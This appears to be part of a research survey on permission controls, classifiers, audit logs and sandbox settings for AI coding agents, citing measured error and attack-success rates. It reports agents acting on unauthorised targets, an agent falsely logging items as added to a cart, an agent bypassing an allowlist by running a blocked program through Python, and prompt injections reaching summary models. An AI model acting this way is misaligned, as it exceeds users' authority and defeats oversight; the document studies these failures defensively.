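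Since an update that Anthropic described in August, the classifier is supposed to block any attempt to send code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. To send them anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier when it explained the design in March 2026.

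| Test | Actions | Errors after the first stage | Errors after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to overeager agents, but it comes from only 52 cases. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

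In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it might interpret a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, its false alarms can outnumber its correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would wrongly block about four of the 999 safe ones and stop the dangerous one 83% of the time, or nearly five false alarms for each correct block. Most of these only make the agent try again, without interrupting the user, whereas every false alarm from a system of prompts takes up the user's time.

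This also affects how to read the evidence from customers. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier was doing real work. But if the false-alarm rate at Gusto was also 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about the same chance of containing a block:

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10$$

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

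In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that were easy to interpret too broadly. The agent had to delete old Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In each task, the targets the user meant were mixed with similar ones it had to leave alone. For example, an agent told to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" should cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4819-x`.

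The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the other 111 actions, which were safe. A language model judged the actions against a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases.

The agent made 93 of the changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without classifier review, and 51 of these edits were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its decisions did little to distinguish between them.

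Auto mode also made little difference to the final results. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two tests found such different rates

The 17% and the 81% describe different actions, and Ji and colleagues themselves warn against comparing them directly.

| | Anthropic's test | Independent test |
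|---|---|---|
| Source of the dangerous actions | Employees' real sessions | Tasks designed to be ambiguous |
| What counted as dangerous | An employee had refused the action, or somebody had flagged it later | The action affected any target outside the user's request |
| Number of dangerous actions | 52 | 142 |
| Missed | 17% | 81.0%, or 70.3% of those the classifier examined |

Anthropic's sample contains only actions that somebody noticed. People are more likely to notice a deleted branch than a wrongly cancelled job with a similar name, so the sample probably leaves out many subtler mistakes. Ji and colleagues filled their test with these subtler mistakes, so 81% would be far too high as an estimate for a normal day's work.

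The definitions also differ in how serious an action has to be to count. The independent test treated cancelling the wrong job in a low-priority queue as a failure, while Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to prevent destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates why scope matters even in a small task. A user asks an agent to clean up a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish and an old backup of credentials. One command would delete all three, but the user only wanted the rubbish deleted.

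The file edits explain only part of the difference, since the miss rate falls from 81.0% to 70.3% without them. Missing information is another likely cause. The classifier often has to decide whether a job or branch belongs to the user, and the answer may be in a tool result that Anthropic has removed.

The test environment probably exaggerated the problem with file edits. In the tasks about stored files, agents often edited `objects.json`, a local file that represented the storage service, and Ji and colleagues counted this as deleting the files. In a real project, editing a local file like this usually wouldn't delete anything from a remote service. Without these tasks, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions (64%). Some project files do have real effects, such as those that control how a program is deployed. File operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier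 in a later version of Claude Code, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

Since the independent test in April, Anthropic has given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. The safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to test these changes, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than the ordinary misunderstandings in the independent test, so this improvement doesn't show how auto mode would now handle ambiguous requests.

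In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the reviewer.

### Predicting what the user would choose

A program could also learn the user's preferences from past decisions and apply them to new requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share with a tool, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

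The researchers then built a program that combines two methods. A language model uses the person's earlier decisions and a few personal details, such as their age and how much they value privacy. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use for recommendations, adds the choices of people with similar histories.

The program predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions correctly. About 69% of the decisions were to share the data, so a program that always predicted sharing would have been right that often. Without any of the user's past decisions, the program did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

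The program would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases in which the person wanted it kept private. Restricting the program to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then decided only 25.9% of the cases, and the user would still have to decide the rest.

These results cover only "always" and "never" decisions. The researchers left answers that applied to a single occasion out of the prediction test, although on average these made up more than half of participants' answers. The program therefore did not learn from the cases in which people wanted to be asked again.

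People also disagreed most about sensitive data, such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, and least about data such as music history. Other users' choices are therefore least helpful where a mistake would do the most damage. The program's accuracy varied widely from person to person. It was right every time for 12.7% of them, but only 49.0% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

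A program that correctly predicts what a user would approve can still make a bad decision, because the user may be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a program that learns from those choices will repeat the mistake. The study covered only data sharing, but the same problem would arise with deleting files or running commands. If Dana approves nearly every prompt without reading it, a program trained on her answers will learn to approve nearly everything.

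## What do logs and audit summaries add?

When a standing rule, a sandbox or a classifier lets an action run, nobody reviews it first. Dana or a colleague can use a record to review it later. It's too late to prevent the action by then, but if they know what the agent did and what allowed it, they can still restore a deleted table from a backup, revoke a token or remove the rule that let the command through.

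### From log lines to a two-line summary

A raw log contains whatever a program's developers chose to write out, usually to help them find bugs. A line such as `14:07:22 run_sql ok 41ms` shows that a query succeeded, but not who wanted it or what it changed. A structured audit record has the same named fields for every action, so a reviewer can search by person, tool or rule. This invented record describes one action by Dana's terminal agent:

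```json
{
  "sequence": 118,
  "time": "2026-11-16T14:07:22Z",
  "case": "TASK-2093",
  "agent": "terminal agent on DANAS-LAPTOP",
  "on_behalf_of": "dana",
  "server": "@example/database-server@1.4.2",
  "login": "admin",
  "tool": "run_sql",
  "arguments": "UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped', locker_code = '[REDACTED: access code]' WHERE id = 4071",
  "authority": "ask rule 'change data'; dana chose 'allow once'",
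  "result": "1 row changed",
  "previous_hash": "HASH-OF-RECORD-117"
}
```

The `case` field identifies the task the action belonged to, and `login` gives the database account without its password. The program that wrote the record replaced the customer's locker code with a placeholder because the code opens a parcel locker. The `authority` field shows which rule applied and how Dana answered the prompt.

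An audit summary condenses many such records. A whole day might come down to two lines:

> The agent made 312 tool calls for Dana. Of these, 300 ran without a prompt, 9 ran after she approved them, and a deny rule blocked 3. The first things to check are a public comment posted after a query of the orders table (records 204 and 207) and 3 attempts to drop a table (records 251 to 253).

The query ran without a prompt and Dana approved only the comment, so she may never have connected the comment to the query. She can use the record numbers to check whether the comment contains customers' data.

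### Who writes the record

An agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for side dishes with a pizza. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

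A separate program should record what the agent actually does, as the monitor for Hossain and colleagues' approval ledger did. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks tool calls before they run and can emit an event that lists the agent, the tool and the decision.

Where the recorder runs determines what it can see.

| Recorder | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | Dana's request, her approvals, the calls and their results | What a script does after it starts |
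| Gateway | Calls to the services behind it | Local servers, shell commands and approvals in the editor |
| The service itself, such as the database | The statements that ran, and the account that ran them | Whether Dana or her agent sent them, if both use the same account |

A full account of one action may need all three, which someone then has to match up. Even the server's version number can be uncertain. According to *MCP-38*, the protocol doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so the recorder may have only the number that a remote server reports.

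### Logs that nobody could connect to a decision

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a lender that ran into the matching problem after it had deployed agents to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. Staff and simpler software had previously handled about 100 cases a day, typically taking two to three days for each. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day and passed the rest to staff.

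If a US lender refuses credit, the reasons it gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. An auditor checking a refusal starts from the applicant's case number. One lender's logs of its agents' tool calls were good enough for debugging but didn't include that number, so an auditor couldn't reliably find out which documents and checks had led to a particular applicant's result.

The lender solved this by requiring every tool call to carry the case identifier. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the chain of calls for any case. But the existing tools had no place for the identifier, so developers had to change every tool's interface, then test and validate it again. Guda and colleagues conclude that organisations need to plan for audits before they build their tools, because better logging software can't link calls to a case later if the tools never recorded the identifier.

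The identifier also reduces how much an auditor has to read. If every case produced 20 events, 100 cases a day would produce 730,000 events a year, but an auditor who can search by case would need to read only 20 to review one case.

Complete records don't guarantee correct decisions. The lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept applying the old policy while the new one waited for human approval. Internal auditors noticed this, but the system's own monitoring didn't detect it. Guda and colleagues are inconsistent about the approval step, blaming it for the delay but elsewhere describing it as part of the response to this failure.

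The account comes from people involved in the deployment, and the lender's records are confidential, so outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't include the cost of changing the tools. But other organisations may soon have to do similar work. Guda and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, organisations using high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. For systems that assess creditworthiness, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

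### Gaps, alterations and secrets

Guda and colleagues' design writes one record before a tool runs and another when it finishes. If the system crashes in between, the unmatched first record shows that something started. The records within each case are also numbered consecutively, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering.

Numbering doesn't reveal whether someone has edited a record. A common way to detect this is a hash chain, in which each record's hash depends on the one before:

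$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the content of record $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous record's hash and $H$ is the function that computes the new hash. If someone changes record 118, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in record 119. An intruder who can rewrite the entire log could recompute every later hash, so Dana's company also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where neither she nor her agent can change it.

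Neither method helps if an action never reaches the recorder. Guda and colleagues consider this the main practical weakness of their design. A script that calls a service directly leaves no gap in the numbering, so their automated check could still mark the case as complete.

The recorder also has to redact secrets before it writes each record. This is more important when the log is protected against alteration, because deleting a password from a finished record would break the hash chain. Redaction misses some passwords, so the company should also restrict who can read the log.

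A hash of the original arguments can help an investigator confirm a suspected command without storing its secrets in readable form. But an ordinary hash can expose a weak password. An attacker who knows the rest of the command can try `sunshine` and other common passwords until the hash matches. A keyed hash prevents this, as long as the key stays outside the log and the attacker can't use it.

### What MCP records, and what the NSA asks for

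The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't create an audit record by default. Its specification recommends that applications log tool calls, but leaves the contents of the log to their developers. The July 2026 version deprecated a feature that lets servers send log messages to the client. The feature will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after that release, but new software is advised not to adopt it. Nothing else in the protocol replaces it, according to MCP's documentation for Python developers. The recommended alternatives are standard error output for local servers and, for structured records, OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracking what software does.

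Auditors lose little from this change because the messages were the server's own reports of what it did, and a malicious server could have sent false ones or none.

A separate Model Context Protocol proposal is more useful for audits. It specifies the format of trace identifiers in a request's metadata. If Dana's editor sent a trace identifier with each call, and the gateway and the server both logged it, a reviewer could use it to join their records. Trace identifiers matter more since the July version removed the session identifier from HTTP requests, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* describes. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to send or log one. The lender's developers might have made fewer changes if such a field had existed, though each server would still have had to pass the identifier on.

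In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, but it gives no count. Majeed and colleagues found some logging in nine out of ten open-source applications. They counted partial logs, so the two findings are compatible.

The NSA wants organisations to log:

- every tool call and every call to a model, with the exact parameters and the identities involved
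- cryptographic hashes of the results, where feasible
- a traceable sequence of actions across sessions, with information about the source from HTTP headers where available.

It also recommends detecting repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisations, and sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring.

Logging the exact parameters of each tool call is useful after a break-in, but they may include passwords. The NSA's advice on logging doesn't mention redacting them, so an organisation that followed it literally could store secrets in its logs. The advice also doesn't mention protecting the log against alteration or recording the rule or approval behind each call. Without that record, a reviewer could see that a user's agent had changed an order, but not whether the user had agreed to it.

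### Less to read, and more to leave out

At ten seconds per record, Dana would need 52 minutes to read the day's 312 records. Reading only the nine approved calls and the three blocked ones would take two minutes, which she might manage every day. Putting exceptions first also keeps them from being buried among hundreds of harmless actions, as they are with approval prompts. A summary could also count how often each standing rule applied, so that Dana could delete the ones she no longer needs.

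However, somebody has to decide what counts as an exception. A summary that covered only approved and blocked calls would leave out the 300 that ran without a prompt, which nobody had looked at before. A broad rule for Python programs could have let the agent delete a folder that day, and the deletion wouldn't appear in the summary.

Let $q$ be the share of unauthorised actions that the summary mentions, and $r$ the share of those that the reviewer recognises as a problem. Let $s$ be the share that the same reviewer would find in the full records. A reviewer who reads only the summary finds more of the unauthorised actions if:

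$$q\,r > s$$

With invented values of 0.6 for $q$ and 0.7 for $r$, the reviewer would find 42% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 20% from skimming the full log and 50% from reading it carefully.

A program can produce counts and lists by fixed rules, so its omissions are predictable. A language model could explain unusual actions in plain language, but it might omit one or describe it wrongly. The records can also contain text from an attacker, such as an issue body the agent copied, so a prompt injection could reach the model that writes the summary. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on a summary they can't check. A summary should therefore link to the records, as their ledger does, and show where evidence is missing.

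### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to test how displays of an agent's work affect the people checking it. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists the agent's steps and summarises groups of them. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result. In six attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

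The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart mostly showed that process.

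In the final study, a new display linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's detailed steps. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the normal one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
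| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants rejected wrong answers about 15% faster with the new display, but they accepted just as many wrong answers, and with more confidence. These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for the time saving includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

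The new display may have raised confidence by putting green check marks next to completed requirements. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement falsely recorded as met also got a check mark. Marks based on independent records might be more accurate, but a summary could still make a reviewer too confident about whatever the records left out.

Other studies of such displays don't settle the question. *DiLLS* (2026) gave developers layered summaries of what groups of agents had done, and their average confidence in the failures they identified rose from 3.42 to 4.50, but that doesn't show they were right. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from a model's raw reasoning and 16 or 17 of 18 with visual displays of it, but the questions were too easy to reveal much difference. In Hossain and colleagues' approval study, participants'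 confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the chronological log, so better organisation doesn't always cause false confidence.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have tested whether audit summaries reduce reviewers' work or the number of errors they miss. In the closest study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants checked answers to factual questions. Auditing Dana's agent requires a different kind of judgement, because the reviewer has to decide whether each action was within the agent's authority.

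A useful trial would plant a few unauthorised actions in several days of realistic records and randomly assign reviewers to read either the full records or a summary that links to them. Some of the planted actions should be missing from the summary, because otherwise the trial couldn't measure the harm from omissions. The researchers would need to record how long reviewers took, which actions they missed, how many false alarms they raised, and how confident they were when they missed something.

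Dana can limit her dependence on the summary by also reading some records at random. Suppose that three of the 300 calls that ran without a prompt were unauthorised and that she would recognise any of them. If she read 20 of the 300, her chance of finding at least one would be:

$$1 - \frac{280 \times 279 \times 278}{300 \times 299 \times 298} \approx 0.19$$

At ten seconds per record, this would take her a little over three minutes a day. If the same thing happened on each of 20 working days, her chance of finding at least one unauthorised call during the month would be about 98%. She would probably miss a single harmful call, since her chance of reading that record is only one in 15.

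## How do common configurations compare?

Reading a sample of the log takes Dana a few minutes a day, but she may also have to answer prompts, replace secrets and keep files up to date. Her total work and the protection she gets depend on which controls she combines.

### Four configurations for the same three servers

Dana could connect her editor and terminal agent to the three servers in any of these ways:

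- Configuration A keeps both secrets in the configuration files and prompts her for every tool call.
- Configuration B is the same, except that broad standing approvals let most calls run without a prompt.
- Configuration C fetches the secrets from a credential store, runs shell commands and the local servers in a sandbox, and has a model review the agent's actions.
- Configuration D reaches the code-hosting service and the database through a gateway, with short-lived tokens, an allowlist, and prompts only for irreversible actions.

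The counts in the table below are illustrative. They follow from these assumptions, not from measurements:

- Both applications are open and support all the controls. Each starts its own copy of every local server. Dana is working on one project, which has no server list of its own.
- Each application has one file for its server list and one for its approval settings. C adds a script that fetches the secrets and a file that defines the sandbox. D adds the gateway's policy file.
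- Five tools can change something: the shell, and the tools for writing files, posting comments, deleting repositories and running any SQL statement. In D, the allowlist removes repository deletion and replaces the SQL tool with two narrow ones, which look up orders and delete cancelled ones.
- A task takes 60 tool calls. Six are irreversible and, in D, go through the gateway.
- In B, standing approvals cover 54 of the calls, and one saved rule contains the database password.
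- In C, the reviewer never blocks so many actions that the application has to ask Dana.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext copies of secrets | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Files to check | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Processes with full user authority | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Reachable state-changing tools | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Prompts per task | 60 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Main remaining failure | Dana approves a harmful call without reading it | A saved rule lets a harmful call run | The reviewer allows a harmful call that the sandbox permits | A shell command damages local files without passing through the gateway |

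The six processes in A and B are the two applications and the two local servers that each one runs. The sandbox in C confines all the server processes, so only the applications are counted. In D, the gateway replaces the local database server, but each application still runs an unconfined `files` server. The count leaves out shell commands, which also have Dana's full authority in every configuration except C.

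B has 54 fewer prompts than A only because it checks less, and nothing in it limits what the agent can do. C has the fewest prompts but the most files to maintain. A command to drop a table can still get through C's sandbox if the reviewer allows it. Giving the server that handles the command the `order_reader` account would prevent this without adding a prompt.

D is a bigger improvement than the drop from five tools to four suggests, because a tool that deletes cancelled orders can do far less damage than one that accepts any SQL. Adding C's sandbox to D would also confine the `files` servers and shell commands, but would mean maintaining one more file. For an organisation that already runs a gateway, the combination looks better than C or D alone.

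### How long the prompts take to read

The approval study by Hossain and colleagues gives median decision times of 16.3 seconds for a prompt with a short description and 33.2 seconds for their evidence-rich ledger. If A uses the short prompts and D uses the ledger, the reading time per task is:

$$60 \times 16.3\ \text{s} = 978\ \text{s} \approx 16.3\ \text{minutes}$$

$$6 \times 33.2\ \text{s} \approx 199\ \text{s} \approx 3.3\ \text{minutes}$$

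D saves 13 minutes over B because it asks less often, even though each of its prompts takes twice as long. Its six prompts would take only 1.6 minutes if they were as short as B's. If D asked about 30 of the 60 calls, it would save no time.

The longer prompts helped people understand what they were approving. Volunteers scored 81.7% on comprehension with the ledger and 57.1% with the short description.

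These times come from volunteers reading unfamiliar scenarios, so they may be too long for a developer who sees similar commands every day. If Dana took five seconds over each short prompt, A would need five minutes per task, and D would save less than two minutes. But at five seconds, she might have stopped reading the prompts. The estimates could also be too low, because they multiply a median, and a few slow decisions may push the average well above it.

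### Why a single burden score would hide trade-offs

It is tempting to add up all this work and choose the configuration with the lowest total. Suppose Dana completes $n$ tasks a month, spends $t$ minutes per task on prompts, and spends $m$ minutes a month checking each of $F$ files. Her monthly burden $H$ is:

$$H = n\,t + m\,F$$

With an assumed ten minutes per file, the totals in minutes are:

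| Tasks per month | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 122 | 48 | 60 | 67 |
| 40 | 692 | 105 | 60 | 183 |

B has the lowest score if Dana uses the agent occasionally, and C has the lowest if she uses it often. Neither result accounts for B's five plaintext copies of secrets or the fact that almost nobody checks B's calls.

Adding penalty points for these risks would require deciding how many minutes of reading should count the same as a stored password, and that depends on what the password gives access to. A total also wouldn't show that the prompts take up Dana's time, while an administrator maintains the gateway's policy for everyone.

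Minimum requirements avoid part of this problem because a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a maturity model that places a released version of an agent on one of eight levels, from zero to seven stripes.

In AgentStripes, language models rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, including limits on how long the agent can run, control of consequential actions and protection of secrets. A separate grade shows how strong the evidence is, from documentation to independent testing. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a score and check the minimum requirements for each level. An agent can earn two stripes from its code and documentation, but it must demonstrate its safety behaviour in actual runs to earn more.

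Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent repositories without running them, so none could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 received no level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. The levels depend heavily on which files the judges see. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw a different selection of evidence. The researchers revised the rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels.

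Even a validated version of AgentStripes couldn't help Dana choose between her configurations, because it rates a release of an agent, not how somebody has set it up. The same release would have the same number of stripes in A and in D. She could still apply the idea of minimum requirements by ruling out every configuration with plaintext secrets or an unrestricted database account, and then comparing the work that the remaining ones require.

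### What 21 products offered in April 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed the human controls in 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Scope settings, which limit the files, tools or networks an agent can reach, were available in 16. Approval prompts were available in 15, and written policies in 14.

None of the 21 offered either of two controls that researchers often study. In one, people label data or tools as trusted or untrusted. The other, intent anchoring, automatically compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

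The survey's main claim is that none of these five categories combines low burden with strong security. Its evidence is a chart on which the researchers placed each category by judgement rather than measurement. They rated approval prompts as strong security because each sensitive action requires consent. But a prompt protects people only if they block dangerous requests, and Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of them.

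The survey's appendix also describes an exception, a research system called RTBAS that asks for approval only for actions it flags as risky. In controlled experiments, it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. No surveyed product had adopted this method, so the claim is more accurate about products than about what is possible.

Rating the categories separately also leaves out the effect of combining them. Many products use two or three layers of protection, and a sandbox can reduce the number of actions that need approval.

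### Whether newer products change the picture

The survey's count of zero for intent anchoring is out of date. Claude Code's auto mode uses a form of it, because its classifier compares the agent's actions with the user's messages. Anthropic described the design in March and began making auto mode the default in August.

Auto mode clearly reduces the burden on users, but its security is harder to judge. The classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study but missed 81% of the unauthorised actions in the independent test with ambiguous requests. Auto mode improves on prompts that people approve without reading, but it doesn't yet disprove the claim.

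Another approach combines scope with approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed platform for scientific computing whose agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the home directory. The developers restrict writes elsewhere because an agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing its configuration. This design should remove many routine prompts while keeping the important ones, although a description of the design can't show how carefully people read the remaining prompts.

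Many products also leave protective controls off until the user enables them. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten security-related features in 40 coding agents, using material available up to 31 August 2026. It confirmed 205 of the 400 possible agent-feature combinations, and 109 of those required the user to turn the feature on.

One of the ten features, automatic approval, weakens security and is better off by default. Excluding that feature from the count, users had to turn on 83 of 175 confirmed protections (47%) themselves. A product may therefore support something like configuration C while most of its users run something closer to B. For the closed-source products, the researchers couldn't determine the status of 69 of 130 combinations.

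Research systems give stronger evidence that security doesn't always require more human work. *ToolFence* (2026) tested automated authorisation of tool calls on a public benchmark. The authorisation reduced the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed under attack, but runs took 1.8 times as long.

An allowlist written by a model may achieve much of this more simply. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model read the task description and chose the necessary tools before the agent started. With this allowlist, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases on 76 test tasks, and performance on ordinary tasks did not fall. A prompt-injection classifier did about as well against attacks (7.9%), but the agent then completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without any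 defence.

AgentWarden stopped very few attacks in its own test, perhaps partly because it chose tools for a broad type of task rather than for each request. Both of the more successful results come from benchmarks of deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well such systems would prevent an agent from overstepping an ambiguous request.

### MCP and command-line tools

Dana could avoid some of these choices by having her agent use command-line programs, such as `psql` for the database, instead of MCP servers. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches on 14 dimensions. It rates MCP better on nine, the command line better on three, and the two tied on the rest.

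| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| MCP better | Output parsing, error handling, access control, audit trail, limits on damage, compliance, separation of users, tool discovery, combining tools |
| Command line better | Setup cost, models' familiarity with the tools, speed on simple tasks |
| Tie | Space taken up in the model's context, range of available tools |

These results rest almost entirely on judgement. Malik and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran no controlled experiment and give no procedure for deciding a winner. They give figures for some dimensions, such as a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds for an MCP call, but rely on argument for most. Counting wins also gives error handling the same weight as limits on damage.

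The comparison favours MCP because it sets an unrestricted shell against a properly configured MCP server. In its database example, the command-line agent logs in as `admin`, while the MCP server allows only reading and hides the credentials. Dana's setup could easily be the other way round. Her MCP server logs in as `admin` and accepts any SQL, whereas `psql` could run in a sandbox with the `order_reader` account.

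At least five of MCP's nine wins (access control, audit trail, limits on damage, compliance and separation of users) depend on this kind of configuration. For example, MCP doesn't create an audit record by default. The comparison also lists human approval as unsupported on the command line, although Claude Code can hold a shell command until the user approves it.

The tie on context space also depends on a favourable setup, in which the agent looks up only the tools it needs rather than loading them all at the start. Malik and colleagues estimate that loading all 80 tools of a GitHub server takes about 55,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. They estimate that looking up only the two tools the agent needs takes 1,570.

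Their recommendation is more convincing than their scores. They suggest command-line tools for local files, builds and Git, and MCP for production data, shared services and anything that needs credentials. This resembles configuration D, which keeps local work on the laptop and routes requests to shared services through a gateway. But D's protection comes from its tokens, narrow tools and gateway rules, and using MCP doesn't guarantee any of them.

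### Experiments that compare configurations

No published experiment appears to compare complete configurations like these four while measuring both security and human work. Yan's study came closest on human work, but all its participants supervised the same simulated assistant, so it didn't vary how the assistant stored credentials or confined its tools.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested security settings in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2,500 trials on 23 programming tasks with misleading instructions hidden in places such as project files, tool descriptions and web services. One set of automatic checks measured how much of the attack succeeded, and another measured how much of the legitimate task the agent completed. Six of the nine settings gave these results:

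| Setting | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |

Each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so the table doesn't show that a denylist is better than an allowlist. When automatic approval was off, a second model answered the permission requests, so the first row compares automated review with no review. That is closer to comparing C with B than to testing what a person would do in A.

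Network isolation reduced task success because some tasks needed the network. In one, the agent had to download packages from a registry, and installing them ran a program that sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the download and the data theft. A sandbox like C's, which permits chosen addresses, could allow the download, but it would have to be configured correctly for each project.

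Settings with similar names also had different effects in different products. Restricting file paths reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. The allowlist also failed in one run, when the agent Qwen Code refused to start a malicious checking program directly but then ran it through Python, which was on the list. A table like the one for Dana's configurations therefore shows which controls someone has chosen, and testing is needed to find out whether they work.

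Two other studies added layers of protection step by step. One of them, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), tested eight versions of a system that checks an agent's actions before running them. Attacks succeeded in 98.3% of cases without the system and 7.7% with all its layers. Adding the last layer, a sandbox, cut the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. The complete system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

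Jing simulated the sandbox for the main test. When he ran 66 attacks in the real sandbox, the overall rate was almost the same (7.6%), but many individual results differed. The tests also exposed mistakes that a review of the design had missed. For example, in an early version, an agent could get approval for a file, replace its contents and then run it.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) measured how rules about data affected safety and usefulness. With rules that only controlled access to whole records, 53.3% of runs had a violation, and 21.8% were both safe and useful. With every layer of rules in place, no run had a violation, and 63.0% were safe and useful. Relying on a reviewer instead led to violations in 58.6% of runs. The stricter rules blocked more of the requested work, but more of what the agent completed was safe.

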